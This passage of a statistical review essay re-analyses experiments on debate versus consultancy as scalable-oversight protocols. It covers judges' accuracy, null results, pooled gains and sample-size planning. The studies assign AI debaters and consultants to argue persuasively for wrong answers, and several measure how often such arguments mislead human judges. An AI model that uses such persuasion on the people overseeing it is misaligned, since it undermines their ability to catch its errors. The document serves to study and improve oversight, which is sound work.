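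The non-significant result implies that the standard error was at least 0.8 points, because a smaller one would have made a difference of 1.7 points significant, but it sets no upper limit. The two-turn study is fair evidence against a gain of 10 points, which would fit the data only if the standard deviation were above 19 points, but it is inconclusive about a gain of 5 points.

These intervals also describe only the questions in the study, and an interval for new questions would be wider.

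### Who the judges were

The judges in the two-turn study were chosen much more carefully than the Mechanical Turk workers. The team rated 56 of 144 applicants as strong candidates, hired 32 for a pilot, and kept the 16 who performed best in the pilot when they could see the story.

Choosing good judges doesn't favor either condition, since the same people served in both, but it does change the question to whether arguments help good judges. These judges were right 81% of the time with snippets under the original bonuses, not counting abstentions, so a gain of 5 points would have closed perhaps half of the gap to the best achievable accuracy. People who are good at finding the relevant part of a story may also need arguments less. Weaker judges could have gained more from the arguments, or been fooled more often.

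Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when the stakes are low, because the 3.3-point loss under the original bonuses disappeared under the stricter ones. The evidence for this is weak. The effect of the arguments did not differ significantly between the two bonus schemes, and the stricter bonuses came later, when the judges had more practice.

Poorly written arguments are unlikely to explain the null result. Members of the team read four of the stories and scored the arguments and rebuttals from 1 to 10 for how close each came to the best possible one. The average scores were all above 7, and at least 85% of the rebuttals responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

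The questions may explain more of the null result. Some were about facts, and a writer defending the wrong answer had to lie or quote misleadingly. Others were about interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some degree. An opponent can expose a false claim about what happened, but may have nothing to expose when the other answer is only a slightly worse reading.

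### When judges cannot see the story

Judges in both studies could consult the story. Michael and colleagues think this partly explains why their own debates, whose judges could not see the story, did better. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention. They describe the earlier judges as having 90 seconds with the text, but the limit in the two-turn study was five minutes. This strengthens their explanation, because five minutes is enough to read perhaps a quarter of a story and search the rest.

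Their other two explanations are that judges could question the debaters and could continue for as many rounds as they wanted. A debater who knows there could always be another round has more reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute later. In the 2022 studies, no one replied to the last writer.

Some evidence suggests that extra rounds alone are not enough. The two-turn study added a round and found no benefit, although it could have missed a gain of 5 points. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI debaters argued about hidden QuALITY stories, and an AI judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, AI judges did as well on code and logic problems with a critic's opening speech as with a full debate. Neither paper tested whether people benefit from asking questions.

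Hiding the source may not be necessary either. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI debaters had no secret text, only greater general ability than the human judges, and the judges' accuracy still rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. These experiments also differ from the 2022 studies in using people's beliefs before the debate as the baseline and in using topics chosen to be unfamiliar.

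The studies also used different comparison conditions, which Michael and colleagues do not list among their explanations. They compared debate with consultancy, while Parrish and colleagues compared it with quotations that both sides had selected, along with access to the story. Debate could easily be 10 points better than listening to one unreliable expert and no better than reading both sides' evidence, so the positive result and the null results do not contradict each other. To find out whether hiding the story matters, a researcher would have to change only that and keep the same judges, debaters and comparison condition.

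## Null results from judges who already lean towards an answer

In the reading-comprehension studies, judges had little reason to favor either answer before they read anything. People who oversee AI systems often will, because they may hold beliefs about the subject or know that the model is usually right. A protocol can then lead some judges to correct a mistake and others to abandon a correct answer, and if these effects balance, average accuracy hardly changes. Two newer sets of experiments, by Recchia and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, used judges who already leaned towards an answer.

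### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues told their 192 participants that the AI model they would question, GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. Each participant got three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had answered wrongly. Before questioning the model, a randomly chosen half read two arguments it had written, one for each answer, which is close to a one-round debate. The other half, the comparison group, questioned the model without reading the arguments.

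Participants who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time (95% interval 69% to 77%), and the others 69% (65% to 73%). The paper reports no overall advantage. Each interval extends about 4 points either side, so each standard error is about 2 points and the standard error of the difference is

√(2.04² + 2.04²) ≈ 2.9 points.

The gain is therefore about 4 points, with an interval of roughly −2 to +10. This null result is inconclusive for a laboratory that would act on a gain of 5 points. A gain of 10 points is at the edge of the interval.

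The arguments group may also have started slightly behind. The paper's regression estimates accuracy in the group without arguments at 56.2% before the conversation and 69.0% after it. For the hypothesis that arguments would increase the improvement, the paper gives a coefficient of −0.12 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.43), but this coefficient seems to describe a gap that existed before anyone read an argument. Subtracting 0.12 from the log-odds of 56.2% gives 53.2%, and the average of those two percentages is about 55%, the accuracy the paper reports for all participants before they had any help. On this reading, accuracy would have risen from 53% to 73% with arguments and from 56% to 69% without them. The difference in improvement would be about 7 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to +17 if we treat the answers as independent. This is no more conclusive, but it makes a gain of 5 points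 look quite possible.

The study was too small for this comparison because the team had chosen the sample size to compare the average of all 192 people with the model's fixed 75%. That average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing one half of these people with the other doubles the standard error. The study had an 85% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in the planned test, but only about a 28% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the halves.

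### When the model is wrong

An exploratory analysis found that arguments did raise accuracy on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The paper shows the size of this gain only in a chart, but we can estimate it. 192 participants each answered one such question, and 72 were correct. For an ordinary comparison of two groups to give a p-value that low, about 48 of the 72 correct answers must have come from people who saw the arguments. Their accuracy would have been about 50%, compared with 25% for those who didn't see them.

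The overall figures then imply that where the model was right, accuracy was about 81% with arguments and 84% without. The average gain is

a × (gain when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (gain when the model is wrong),

where a is the model's accuracy. Here that is 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 25 = 4 points.

Recchia and colleagues say they did not find a tradeoff of this kind. But the interval for the 3-point loss runs from about −9 to +3, so the data do not rule one out.

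If the two effects stayed the same, the average gain would depend heavily on how often the model was right. The arguments would appear to do nothing with a model that was right 90% of the time, but to add 11 points with one that was wrong half the time, as consultants are by design. A laboratory that wants oversight to catch errors should care most about the questions the model gets wrong, and an average over mostly correct answers gives those questions little weight.

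Other measurements suggest why the arguments helped in some cases and hurt in others. After the conversation, people who had not seen the arguments gave the model's answer about 5 times the odds they had given it before, compared with about 3 times for people who had seen them. The arguments made people less deferential, which helps when the model is wrong and can hurt when it is right. The overall result for accuracy was null, but the arguments made people's stated probabilities measurably worse, as shown by their Brier scores, which penalize squared error (0.376 compared with 0.329 without the arguments, p = 0.006).

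The gain on wrong-model questions needs replication because the team had not planned that analysis. The label "wrong" is also imperfect. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Judges would find fewer contradictions with a more consistent model.

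### A precise null result

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered the same 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

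People with the suggestions averaged 73% (standard deviation 6 points), and people without them 74% (standard deviation 4 points). With about 53 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(6²/53 + 4²/53) ≈ 1.0 point.

The reported p-value of 0.19 implies that the unrounded difference was about −1.3 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to +1. This null result is informative because the interval excludes a gain of 2 points or more.

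That interval accounts for differences between judges but not for the choice of questions. If the effect of the suggestions varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would be about −7 to +5 and would barely exclude a gain of 5 points.

The result is precise partly because the participants behaved similarly. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 75%. If each answer in the control group had independently had a 74% chance of being right, scores would have varied by about 6 points from person to person. They varied by 4, which suggests that people got the same questions right, as they would if they mostly deferred to the model.

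Higher scores were possible, as shown by ten other people who answered the questions using web searches without any AI help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The average for the ten was 73%, which the paper calls comparable to the other groups. But with so few people, their accuracy could plausibly be 10 points below the control group's or 8 points above it, so the comparison can't show whether seeing GPT-4's answer helped or hurt.

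In this experiment, accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong did not differ significantly between the groups, so the average was not hiding a benefit on the hard cases. The suggestions made people trust GPT-4 somewhat less when it was right, but no more skeptical when it was wrong. In a mixed model of stated probabilities, confidence in the correct answer rose slightly less with the suggestions than without them (p = 0.010), so "no advantage" is a better description than "no effect".

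Both groups ended their research more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer. The experiment therefore rules out a worthwhile gain from these suggestions, but better ones might still help. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

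### Debate and consultancy, before and after

Carro and colleagues asked their judges about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The judges first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one. The researchers called judges "grounded" if they chose correctly and "erroneous" if they did not. The judges then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, played both the debaters and the consultant.

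After a debate, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028). After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people (p = 1.0). The paper concludes that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

These p-values include a Holm correction, which raises each one to allow for the number of tests in the same family. Without it, a study that runs many tests would probably find something significant by chance. But the correction also makes null results easier to misread. The p-value for consultancy is 1.0, yet the interval for the change runs from about −17 to +12 points, so a sizeable effect in either direction is still possible. In another group, 127 people read a debate before discussing it with each other, and the debate raised their accuracy by 11 points. The p-value would be about 0.01 if we treated these people as independent, but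 it was 0.118 after the paper's correction.

### Significant in one group and not in the other

Each of the two headline tests compares a group with its own starting point. To find out whether debate works better than consultancy, we have to compare the two groups with each other. The difference in final accuracy is 57.6 − 48.8 ≈ 9 points, with a standard error of

√(0.576 × 0.424 / 92 + 0.488 × 0.513 / 80) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 points.

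The interval runs from −6 to +24 points (p = 0.24). Debate may be much better than consultancy, but this comparison does not show that it is better.

Gelman and Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). It can occur even when the p-values are far apart. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would treat as strong evidence and no evidence. These correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. If two identical experiments produced them, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times each experiment's own. The gap would then be only 1.53/√2 ≈ 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

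Just as identical studies can disagree by chance, separate tests can suggest a difference between protocols that work equally well. If each before-and-after test has power π, the probability that exactly one is significant is

2π(1 − π).

This is 50% when π is 0.5. Even when neither protocol has any effect, and π is therefore 0.05, it is 9.5%, nearly twice the intended error rate. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, a paper on medical trials, gives the same two figures and calls the practice invalid.

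In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who had the model's help without the opposing arguments were significantly less accurate than the model alone (69% compared with 75%, p = 0.003). People who also saw the arguments were not significantly less accurate than the model (73% compared with 75%, p = 0.37). These results don't show that the arguments improved people's accuracy, because the direct comparison between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.17.

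The other case is in the research-suggestions experiment, which the team ran in two waves. The suggestions significantly reduced accuracy in the first wave of 67 people (72% compared with 74%, p = 0.027) but not in the second wave of 39 (75% compared with 74%, p = 0.54). Between the waves, the team added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that these changes may have influenced the results, though they also mention the smaller second sample. The effects in the two waves differ by 3 or 4 points, depending on rounding, with a standard error of about 2.2. The p-value for this difference is between 0.07 and 0.17, so the effects may not really differ.

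### Unequal starting points

A defender of debate could argue that comparing only the final scores understates its effect, because the debate group began 10 points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead. That is a relative gain of 19 points, with an interval of 2 to 36 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.03.

But comparing changes can overstate the effect on a group that starts low. If its low score is partly bad luck, the score will tend to rise even if the debate has no effect. The debate group scored 41% before the debate, below the 50% expected from guessing. *On trial outcomes measured at baseline and after follow-up* points out that small randomized groups can differ at the start by chance. Chance may not be the only cause here, because judges for the five conditions seem to have been recruited in separate rounds, at different rates of pay. Also, 60% of the consultancy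 group were grounded, compared with 51% of the debate group.

A fairer method is to compare people who gave the same first answer. We can calculate the difference between debate and consultancy separately for people who began right and people who began wrong, then average the two differences. This gives a gain of 14 points, with an interval of 0 to 27.

The paper also contains data on debate that its headline comparison doesn't use. Two other groups did the same as the debate group, reading a debate and answering alone, before joining a discussion with either other people or two AI models. Their accuracy at that stage had risen by 11 and 4 points, compared with 16 points in the debate group. Across all three groups, the 324 people who read a debate on the statement they were judging went from 48.5% to 58.6% accuracy, a rise of 10 points with an interval of 5 to 16.

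| Debate minus consultancy | Headline group (92 people) | All three debate groups (324 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | +9 points (−6 to +24) | +10 points (−2 to +22) |
| Change in accuracy | +19 points (+2 to +36) | +13 points (−3 to +28) |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answer | +14 points (0 to +27) | +11 points (−1 to +23) |

With all three groups, the starting points are nearly equal and the three methods roughly agree. The best estimate is a gain over consultancy of 10 to 13 points, about what Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. The intervals still include zero, mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancy. For a laboratory with a 5-point threshold, this result is promising but inconclusive.

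The intervals could also be too narrow or off-center. The team recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished very quickly. In groups with too many grounded or erroneous judges, it also removed responses at random to restore the balance. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so the protocol could have affected who remained.

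### Who changed their minds

The paper reports how many people switched in each direction, which shows where debate's advantage came from.

| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate did better than consultancy because it misled far fewer of the people who had started out right. People who started out wrong did correct their judgments through debate, as the paper's title says, but a lone consultant corrected them about as often. Adding the other two debate groups barely changes these results. Across all the debate groups, 84% of readers who began right stayed right, 28 points more than with consultancy (interval 12 to 44). Among those who began wrong, the difference in correction rate was −6 points (−23 to +11).

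A persuasive consultant who is wrong half the time will move people in both directions. Those movements nearly cancel out, so the average change was only −2.5 points even though 34 of 80 people changed their answer. This breakdown was made after the fact and a new study should test it, but it suggests that researchers should always report both switches to the right answer and switches to the wrong one.

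Prior beliefs also make subgroup results harder to interpret. Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among erroneous judges and 9 points among grounded ones. The erroneous judges gained more because they started with more wrong answers: 36 of the 45 had the specific question wrong, compared with 18 of the 47 grounded judges. Debate corrected similar shares of these wrong answers, 36% in the erroneous group and 33% in the grounded group, so the larger gain doesn't show that debate works better on people with mistaken beliefs.

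The experiments with AI judges show opposite effects even more clearly. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the incorrect one. Both changes were significant before correction for multiple tests. Because they partly cancelled out, average accuracy fell only from 51.5% to 48.0% (p = 0.58), which on its own would suggest that consultancy had little effect on this judge.

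### A sample planned for a different effect

Carro and colleagues planned their sample size to test the interaction between protocol and prior belief, that is, whether the difference between protocols depends on whether judges' initial beliefs are grounded or erroneous. They assumed a "medium" effect, f = 0.25, where f is the standard deviation of the effects across conditions divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When accuracy is near 50%, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so the assumed effects were typically about 12.5 points in each combination of protocol and belief.

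The calculation gave a sample size of 200, with 20 people in each of ten combinations. The paper describes the interaction as the most demanding effect in the design. But with 40 people per protocol, the study would have had 80% power to distinguish debate from consultancy only if the true gain were at least about 31 points.

The final sample was two and a half times the planned size, but the plan was for a different comparison, so the extra participants did not help much. With 92 and 80 people in the two groups, the study has 80% power only if the true gain in final accuracy is at least about 21 points. If debate truly beats consultancy by 10 points, a study of this size has about a 26% chance of finding a significant difference.

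### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

The evidence that debate's benefit carries over to a different statement on the same subject is equally imprecise. Only 89 people judged a new statement, and the interval for the difference between them and the debate group ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points.

If nothing carried over, people would judge the new statement about as accurately as they judged the first one before the debate (50.6%). The debate group would be ahead by about 7 points, which is well inside the interval. The results are therefore compatible with both complete transfer and no transfer.

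The 58.4% accuracy on the new statements does not establish a benefit by itself either. Its interval runs from 49% to 67%, and the p-value against guessing would be about 0.14 even without correction. The rise from 50.6% is also hard to interpret, because judges saw different statements after the debate, and these may have been easier. A control group that judged the later statements without reading any debate would distinguish an effect of the debate from a difference in difficulty.

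## Pooling small studies and planning a large enough one

The GPT-4 comparison by Michael and colleagues and the comparison by Carro and colleagues are both inconclusive for a laboratory that needs a 5-point gain over consultancy. We can pool them with other comparisons of the same kind, which takes almost no effort, or run a single new study with enough judgments to settle the question.

### Weighting studies by their precision

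Pooling means averaging the measured gains, with more weight on the precise ones. The weights that give the average the smallest standard error are

wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²,

where SEᵢ is the standard error of study i. The pooled gain is Σwᵢdᵢ/Σwᵢ, where dᵢ is the gain that study i measured, and its standard error is 1/√Σwᵢ. Suppose one study measures a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 4, and another measures 10 points with a standard error of 2. The second study gets four times the weight, and the pooled gain is 8.8 points with a standard error of 1.8, smaller than either study's own.

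All the pooled studies should use the same comparison condition. The pool should therefore exclude the 2022 reading-comprehension studies and the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, which did not compare debate with consultancy. It should include two larger experiments.

### Two larger experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden science-fiction stories as Michael and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second copy picked the most persuasive. The team trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. Judges read a finished transcript in some sessions and could question the experts between rounds in others.

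Judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. The gain was significant with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and only just significant when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). The paper does not give the number of sessions for each protocol. However, judges made 161 errors in 953 sessions, so error rates of 12% and 22% imply roughly 490 debates and 465 consultancies. If the judgments are independent, the gain has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from about 5 to 15 points.

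In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were skeptical, believing for example that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. GPT-4o played the experts in three rounds, and judges could ask questions. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. The difference is 10.1 points, with an interval of about 4 to 16 points.

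The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptical ones. This 10.5-point difference is uncertain, with an interval from about −2 to +23 points and p = 0.13 in the paper's own test. As in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate did better partly because it misled fewer people. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

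### The pooled gain

Five comparisons are now available. The first two rows are from Michael and colleagues, and the third is from Carro and colleagues.

| Experts and task | Gain over consultancy | Standard error | Weight in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, hidden stories | +10.5 points | 5.3 | 10% |
| GPT-4, hidden stories | −2.1 points | 6.4 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, science and technology | +8.9 points | 7.6 | 5% |
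| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | +10.1 points | 3.2 | 29% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden stories | +10 points | 2.4 | 49% |

Without the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the pooled gain is 8.3 points, with an interval of 4 to 13. Including it raises the gain to 9.1 points, with an interval of 5.8 to 12.5. On these figures, debate beats consultancy by more than 5 points, although two of the five comparisons were not significant and a third was barely significant.

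The GPT-4 result is 12 points below the average of the other four, with a standard error of 6.6 for that gap (p = 0.07). But we singled it out because it was the lowest of five, and the lowest of five estimates will usually look somewhat out of line. The gap could easily be due to chance, with the protocol working about as well with GPT-4 as elsewhere. It could also reflect GPT-4's weakness as a debater and liar, which Michael and colleagues described.

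### When the true gain differs between studies

These weights assume that every study measures the same true gain, which is hard to believe when the judges, experts and questions all differ. A random-effects model instead assumes that true gains vary between studies with some standard deviation T. The weights become

wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + T²).

A large T makes the weights more equal, because even a perfectly precise study would measure the gain only in its own setting. A large T also widens the interval.

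Researchers usually estimate T from Cochran's Q, the weighted sum of squared distances between each gain and the pooled gain. If all the true gains are equal, Q should be close to the number of studies minus one. Here Q is 3.4 and the expected value is 4, so the measured gains vary slightly less than we would expect from chance alone. The usual estimate of T is therefore zero, and the random-effects result is the same as before.

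Five studies are too few to make that estimate reliable. The same calculation gives a 95% interval for T of zero to about 14 points, and if T were 5 points, the usual test would fail to detect it more than half the time. If a cautious reader sets T to 5, the pooled gain falls to 8.2 points, with an interval of 2 to 14. The true gain in a new setting drawn from the same range would then lie between about −3 and +20 points. This second range matters more to a laboratory with its own judges and questions, and it is wide enough that the protocol could be either useless or excellent there.

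### Clustering, order and selection

Every problem in the individual studies carries over to the pooled interval, and clustering is the easiest to allow for. If the design effect were 2 in every study, the interval would widen to between 4 and 14 points, and a laboratory could no longer be confident of gaining at least 5 points. The interval would reach zero only if the design effect were about 7.5.

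The experiment with half the weight needs particular care because it used only 47 questions, each judged about five times in each version of each protocol. If debate's benefit varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and between judges with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error would rise from 2.4 to about 4.4 points. The pool also includes two comparisons by Michael and colleagues that used the same 19 participants, so if those people were unusually good at judging debates, both estimates would be too high.

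More data does not remove a bias in how a study assigned its judges. In the COVID-19 experiment, all 68 people did consultancies first. The team then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more practiced and probably better judges. Before getting any help, judges were right 63.2% of the time in debate sessions and 61.4% in consultancy sessions. Subtracting this 1.8-point difference reduces the gain from 10.1 points to 8.3, but it does not correct for any extra skill at weighing arguments. Without this experiment, the pooled gain is 8.8 points, with an interval of 5 to 13.

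Michael and colleagues had the opposite order, with months of debates before the first consultancy, and Carro and colleagues seem to have recruited their groups separately. Khan and colleagues avoided these problems by rotating protocols in a Latin square, so each judge met every protocol and each question appeared under every protocol. Once training ended, they also stopped telling judges the right answers, which limited learning. Their result therefore deserves more trust than its sample size alone would suggest.

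### Why small significant results exaggerate

A small study can reach significance only by measuring a large gain. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend working out how much a significant estimate would overstate a plausible true effect, and call the answer the exaggeration ratio. Suppose debate truly adds 5 points in each of these settings:

| Experts | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant result |
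|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 18 points |
| Humans | 15% | 13 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 8 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 7 points |

A significant result from a study as small as the one with human experts would exaggerate a true gain of 5 points by a factor of more than two and a half. If researchers published only significant results, we would expect the smallest studies to report the biggest gains. The estimates, in the order of the table, are 9, 10.5, 10 and 10 points, which do not show this pattern, and the 9-point estimate was published even though it was not significant. Four studies are too few for a strong test, but the lack of a pattern is reassuring.

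It would take nine unpublished studies to change the conclusion by bringing the pooled gain below 5 points. This assumes that each study found a gain of zero and was as precise as the human-expert comparison, which would give it a weight of 0.035, against 0.348 for the whole pool. Each would have taken hundreds of hours of work, so nine seems like a lot for such a small field.

### Studies that stop at the pilot

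In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to test debate with a much larger gap in expertise. They asked people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with AI models arguing for each answer. Five people took part in each of two pilots, for a total of 20 debates and 20 consultancies. The team then dropped the project in that form because the models argued badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on both sides of harder ones.

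The team rightly did not count this as evidence against debate, because consultancy accuracy was too high for the setting to test what they wanted to test. Including the pilots would barely have changed the pooled result anyway. At 80% accuracy, 20 judgments per condition give a standard error of about 13 points for the difference between conditions, so the pilots would have received less than 2% of the weight.

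A more serious concern is how researchers decide which pilots to expand. Reading comprehension with a hidden story became the standard test partly because debate works there. Khan and colleagues first tried ten other sets of questions, with AI models as judges and no hidden information, and debate beat the best simpler method on only one. They reported these failures in an appendix and recommended hidden stories to other researchers. That advice is sensible for studying how debate works, but it means the pooled gain comes from settings where debate had a good chance of succeeding. Correcting for unpublished studies can't show what the gain would have been in the settings researchers abandoned.

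The code pilots also reused workers from the experiments by Khan and colleagues. If small teams keep hiring the same experienced judges, a future pool of studies will contain fewer independent judges than it appears to.

### How many judgments to collect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain from accuracy p₁ to accuracy p₂ at the 0.05 level, a study needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

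independent judgments per condition. The 0.84 leaves a 20% chance that an unlucky estimate falls short of significance.

To rule out a gain of Δ or more when the protocols are in fact equally accurate, a study needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ².

For equivalence in both directions, 1.28 replaces 0.84 because both one-sided tests must succeed. For both to succeed 80% of the time, each can have only a 10% chance of failing.

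Labor is the main cost. Michael estimated that each human debate in his team's study took about two person-hours in total. With AI experts, only the judge's time counts, and it averaged 11 minutes in the COVID-19 experiment. The table gives the combined hours for both conditions, assuming that a consultancy takes as long as a debate.

| Aim | Accuracy assumed | Judgments per condition | Person-hours, human experts | Judge hours, AI experts |
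|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gain | 75% and 85% | 250 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Detect a 5-point gain | 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 4,360 | 400 |
| Rule out a 10-point gain | 78% in both | 210 | 840 | 80 |
| Rule out a 5-point gain | 78% in both | 850 | 3,400 | 310 |
| Show equivalence within 10 points | 78% in both | 290 | 1,160 | 110 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | 78% in both | 1,180 | 4,720 | 430 |

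Halving the gain a study must detect roughly quadruples the work. Detecting a 5-point gain with human experts would take one person more than two years of full-time work, and a design effect of 2 would double that. This workload may explain why Michael and colleagues stopped at 154 human debates. Using AI experts cuts the labor by about nine tenths, so an ordinary research budget could cover a study large enough to detect a 5-point gain.

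The last four rows assume that the true gain is zero. If debate adds 2 points, a team trying to rule out a gain of 5 has a margin of only 3 points, and needs (5/3)² ≈ 2.8 times as many judgments. A team that suspects a small benefit should allow for it when choosing the sample size, or it may collect 850 judgments per condition and still get an inconclusive result.

### More judges or more questions

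The formulas count independent judgments, so it matters how a team spreads its sessions over people and questions. Adding judges reduces uncertainty more than adding sessions for the same judges, but each new judge needs training. Suppose training takes C hours per judge, each session takes c hours, and the true gain varies between judges with standard deviation τ. For a given number of hours, the interval is narrowest when each judge does about

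m = √(C × p(1 − p)/(c × τ²))

sessions in each condition. With ten hours of training, 11-minute sessions, 80% accuracy and a τ of 15 points, m is about 20. With one hour of training it is about 6.

Khan and colleagues gave each judge 48 practice and screening questions and a calibration exercise, which probably took about ten hours. They then collected about 23 debates from each judge. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had much less preparation and averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. Both choices were reasonable if gains vary between judges by about this much.

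The number of questions also limits how small an effect a study can detect. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. If debate's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs at least about 125 questions to reach that standard error, however many people judge them. Suitable questions can be scarce. Judges who have answered one question about a story already know something about it when they reach the next, so Khan and colleagues used each story only once and had just 200 usable questions for all their human experiments.

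### Pairing and starting answers

A paired design compares the two protocols on the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. This is easy with AI judges because a model can judge a debate without remembering the consultancy on the same question. A human judge would remember it, so each question needs two people, one for each protocol. If their verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, pairing reduces the number of judgments needed by about 20%.

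Asking judges for an answer before the session also helps. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's first answers explained about 29% of the variance in their final answers in the debate group, but only 2% in the consultancy group, because the consultant changed so many minds. Adjusting for the first answer would have usefully reduced the amount of data needed for the debate group, but hardly at all for the consultancy group. The question takes only a few seconds, so there is little reason to leave it out.

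### Stated probabilities

A judge's stated probability distinguishes a confident verdict from a guess, while the verdict alone records only whether that probability was above or below 50%. If judges' confidence followed a normal distribution and reflected the evidence well, a study in which judges were 80% accurate would need only about half as many judgments when it analyzed confidence instead of verdicts.

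Real judges do not always report honest probabilities. Khan and colleagues at first showed trainees a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many concluded that the best strategy was always to claim maximum confidence. The team dropped the score and had the judges practice with a calibration game. A probability score also measures something different from accuracy. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, opposing arguments made people's probabilities worse, even though their measured accuracy was slightly higher. A laboratory that will act on verdicts should therefore plan its sample around accuracy and treat better probabilities as a second outcome with its own threshold.

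### Stopping early

A team could also start small and continue only if the result is unclear, but doing this informally produces too many false positives. A team that tests its data halfway and again at the end, stopping whenever p falls below 0.05, will find an effect 8% of the time when there is none. With five evenly spaced tests, this rises to 14%. Adding sessions to a finished study because its p-value was 0.10 creates the same problem.

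The remedy is to plan the extra tests in advance and make each one stricter. With two tests, a p-value cutoff of 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The maximum sample must be about 11% larger to preserve 80% power. But if the true gain is as large as the study assumed, the study ends at the halfway point 46% of the time, so on average it uses about 15% fewer judgments than a study of fixed size.

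Because human debates are expensive, it may be especially useful to stop a study early when a worthwhile gain looks unlikely. A team can decide in advance to stop halfway if the confidence interval already excludes the smallest gain it cares about. To report an informative null, it also needs a stricter cutoff for this test, because each look at the data is another chance to wrongly rule out a real gain. Studies that stop early because of a large gain tend to overestimate it, so anyone pooling them should also include studies that ran to completion.

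### Precision from AI judges

AI judges can reach thousands of verdicts in the time a person needs for a few. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it. In consultancy, the model defends its own answer without a critic. Neither format requires a model to argue for an answer it judges to be wrong.

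They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights recognizing correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. Debate improved this score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. For the other two pairs, both on programming problems, it changed by +1.4 points (interval −0.9 to +3.7) and −0.2 points (−3.4 to +3.1). Both intervals exclude a 5-point gain, which none of the comparisons with human judges in the pool can do. If human judges were scored by accuracy, matching the 1.2-point standard error of the +1.4-point result would take about 2,200 independent judgments per condition.

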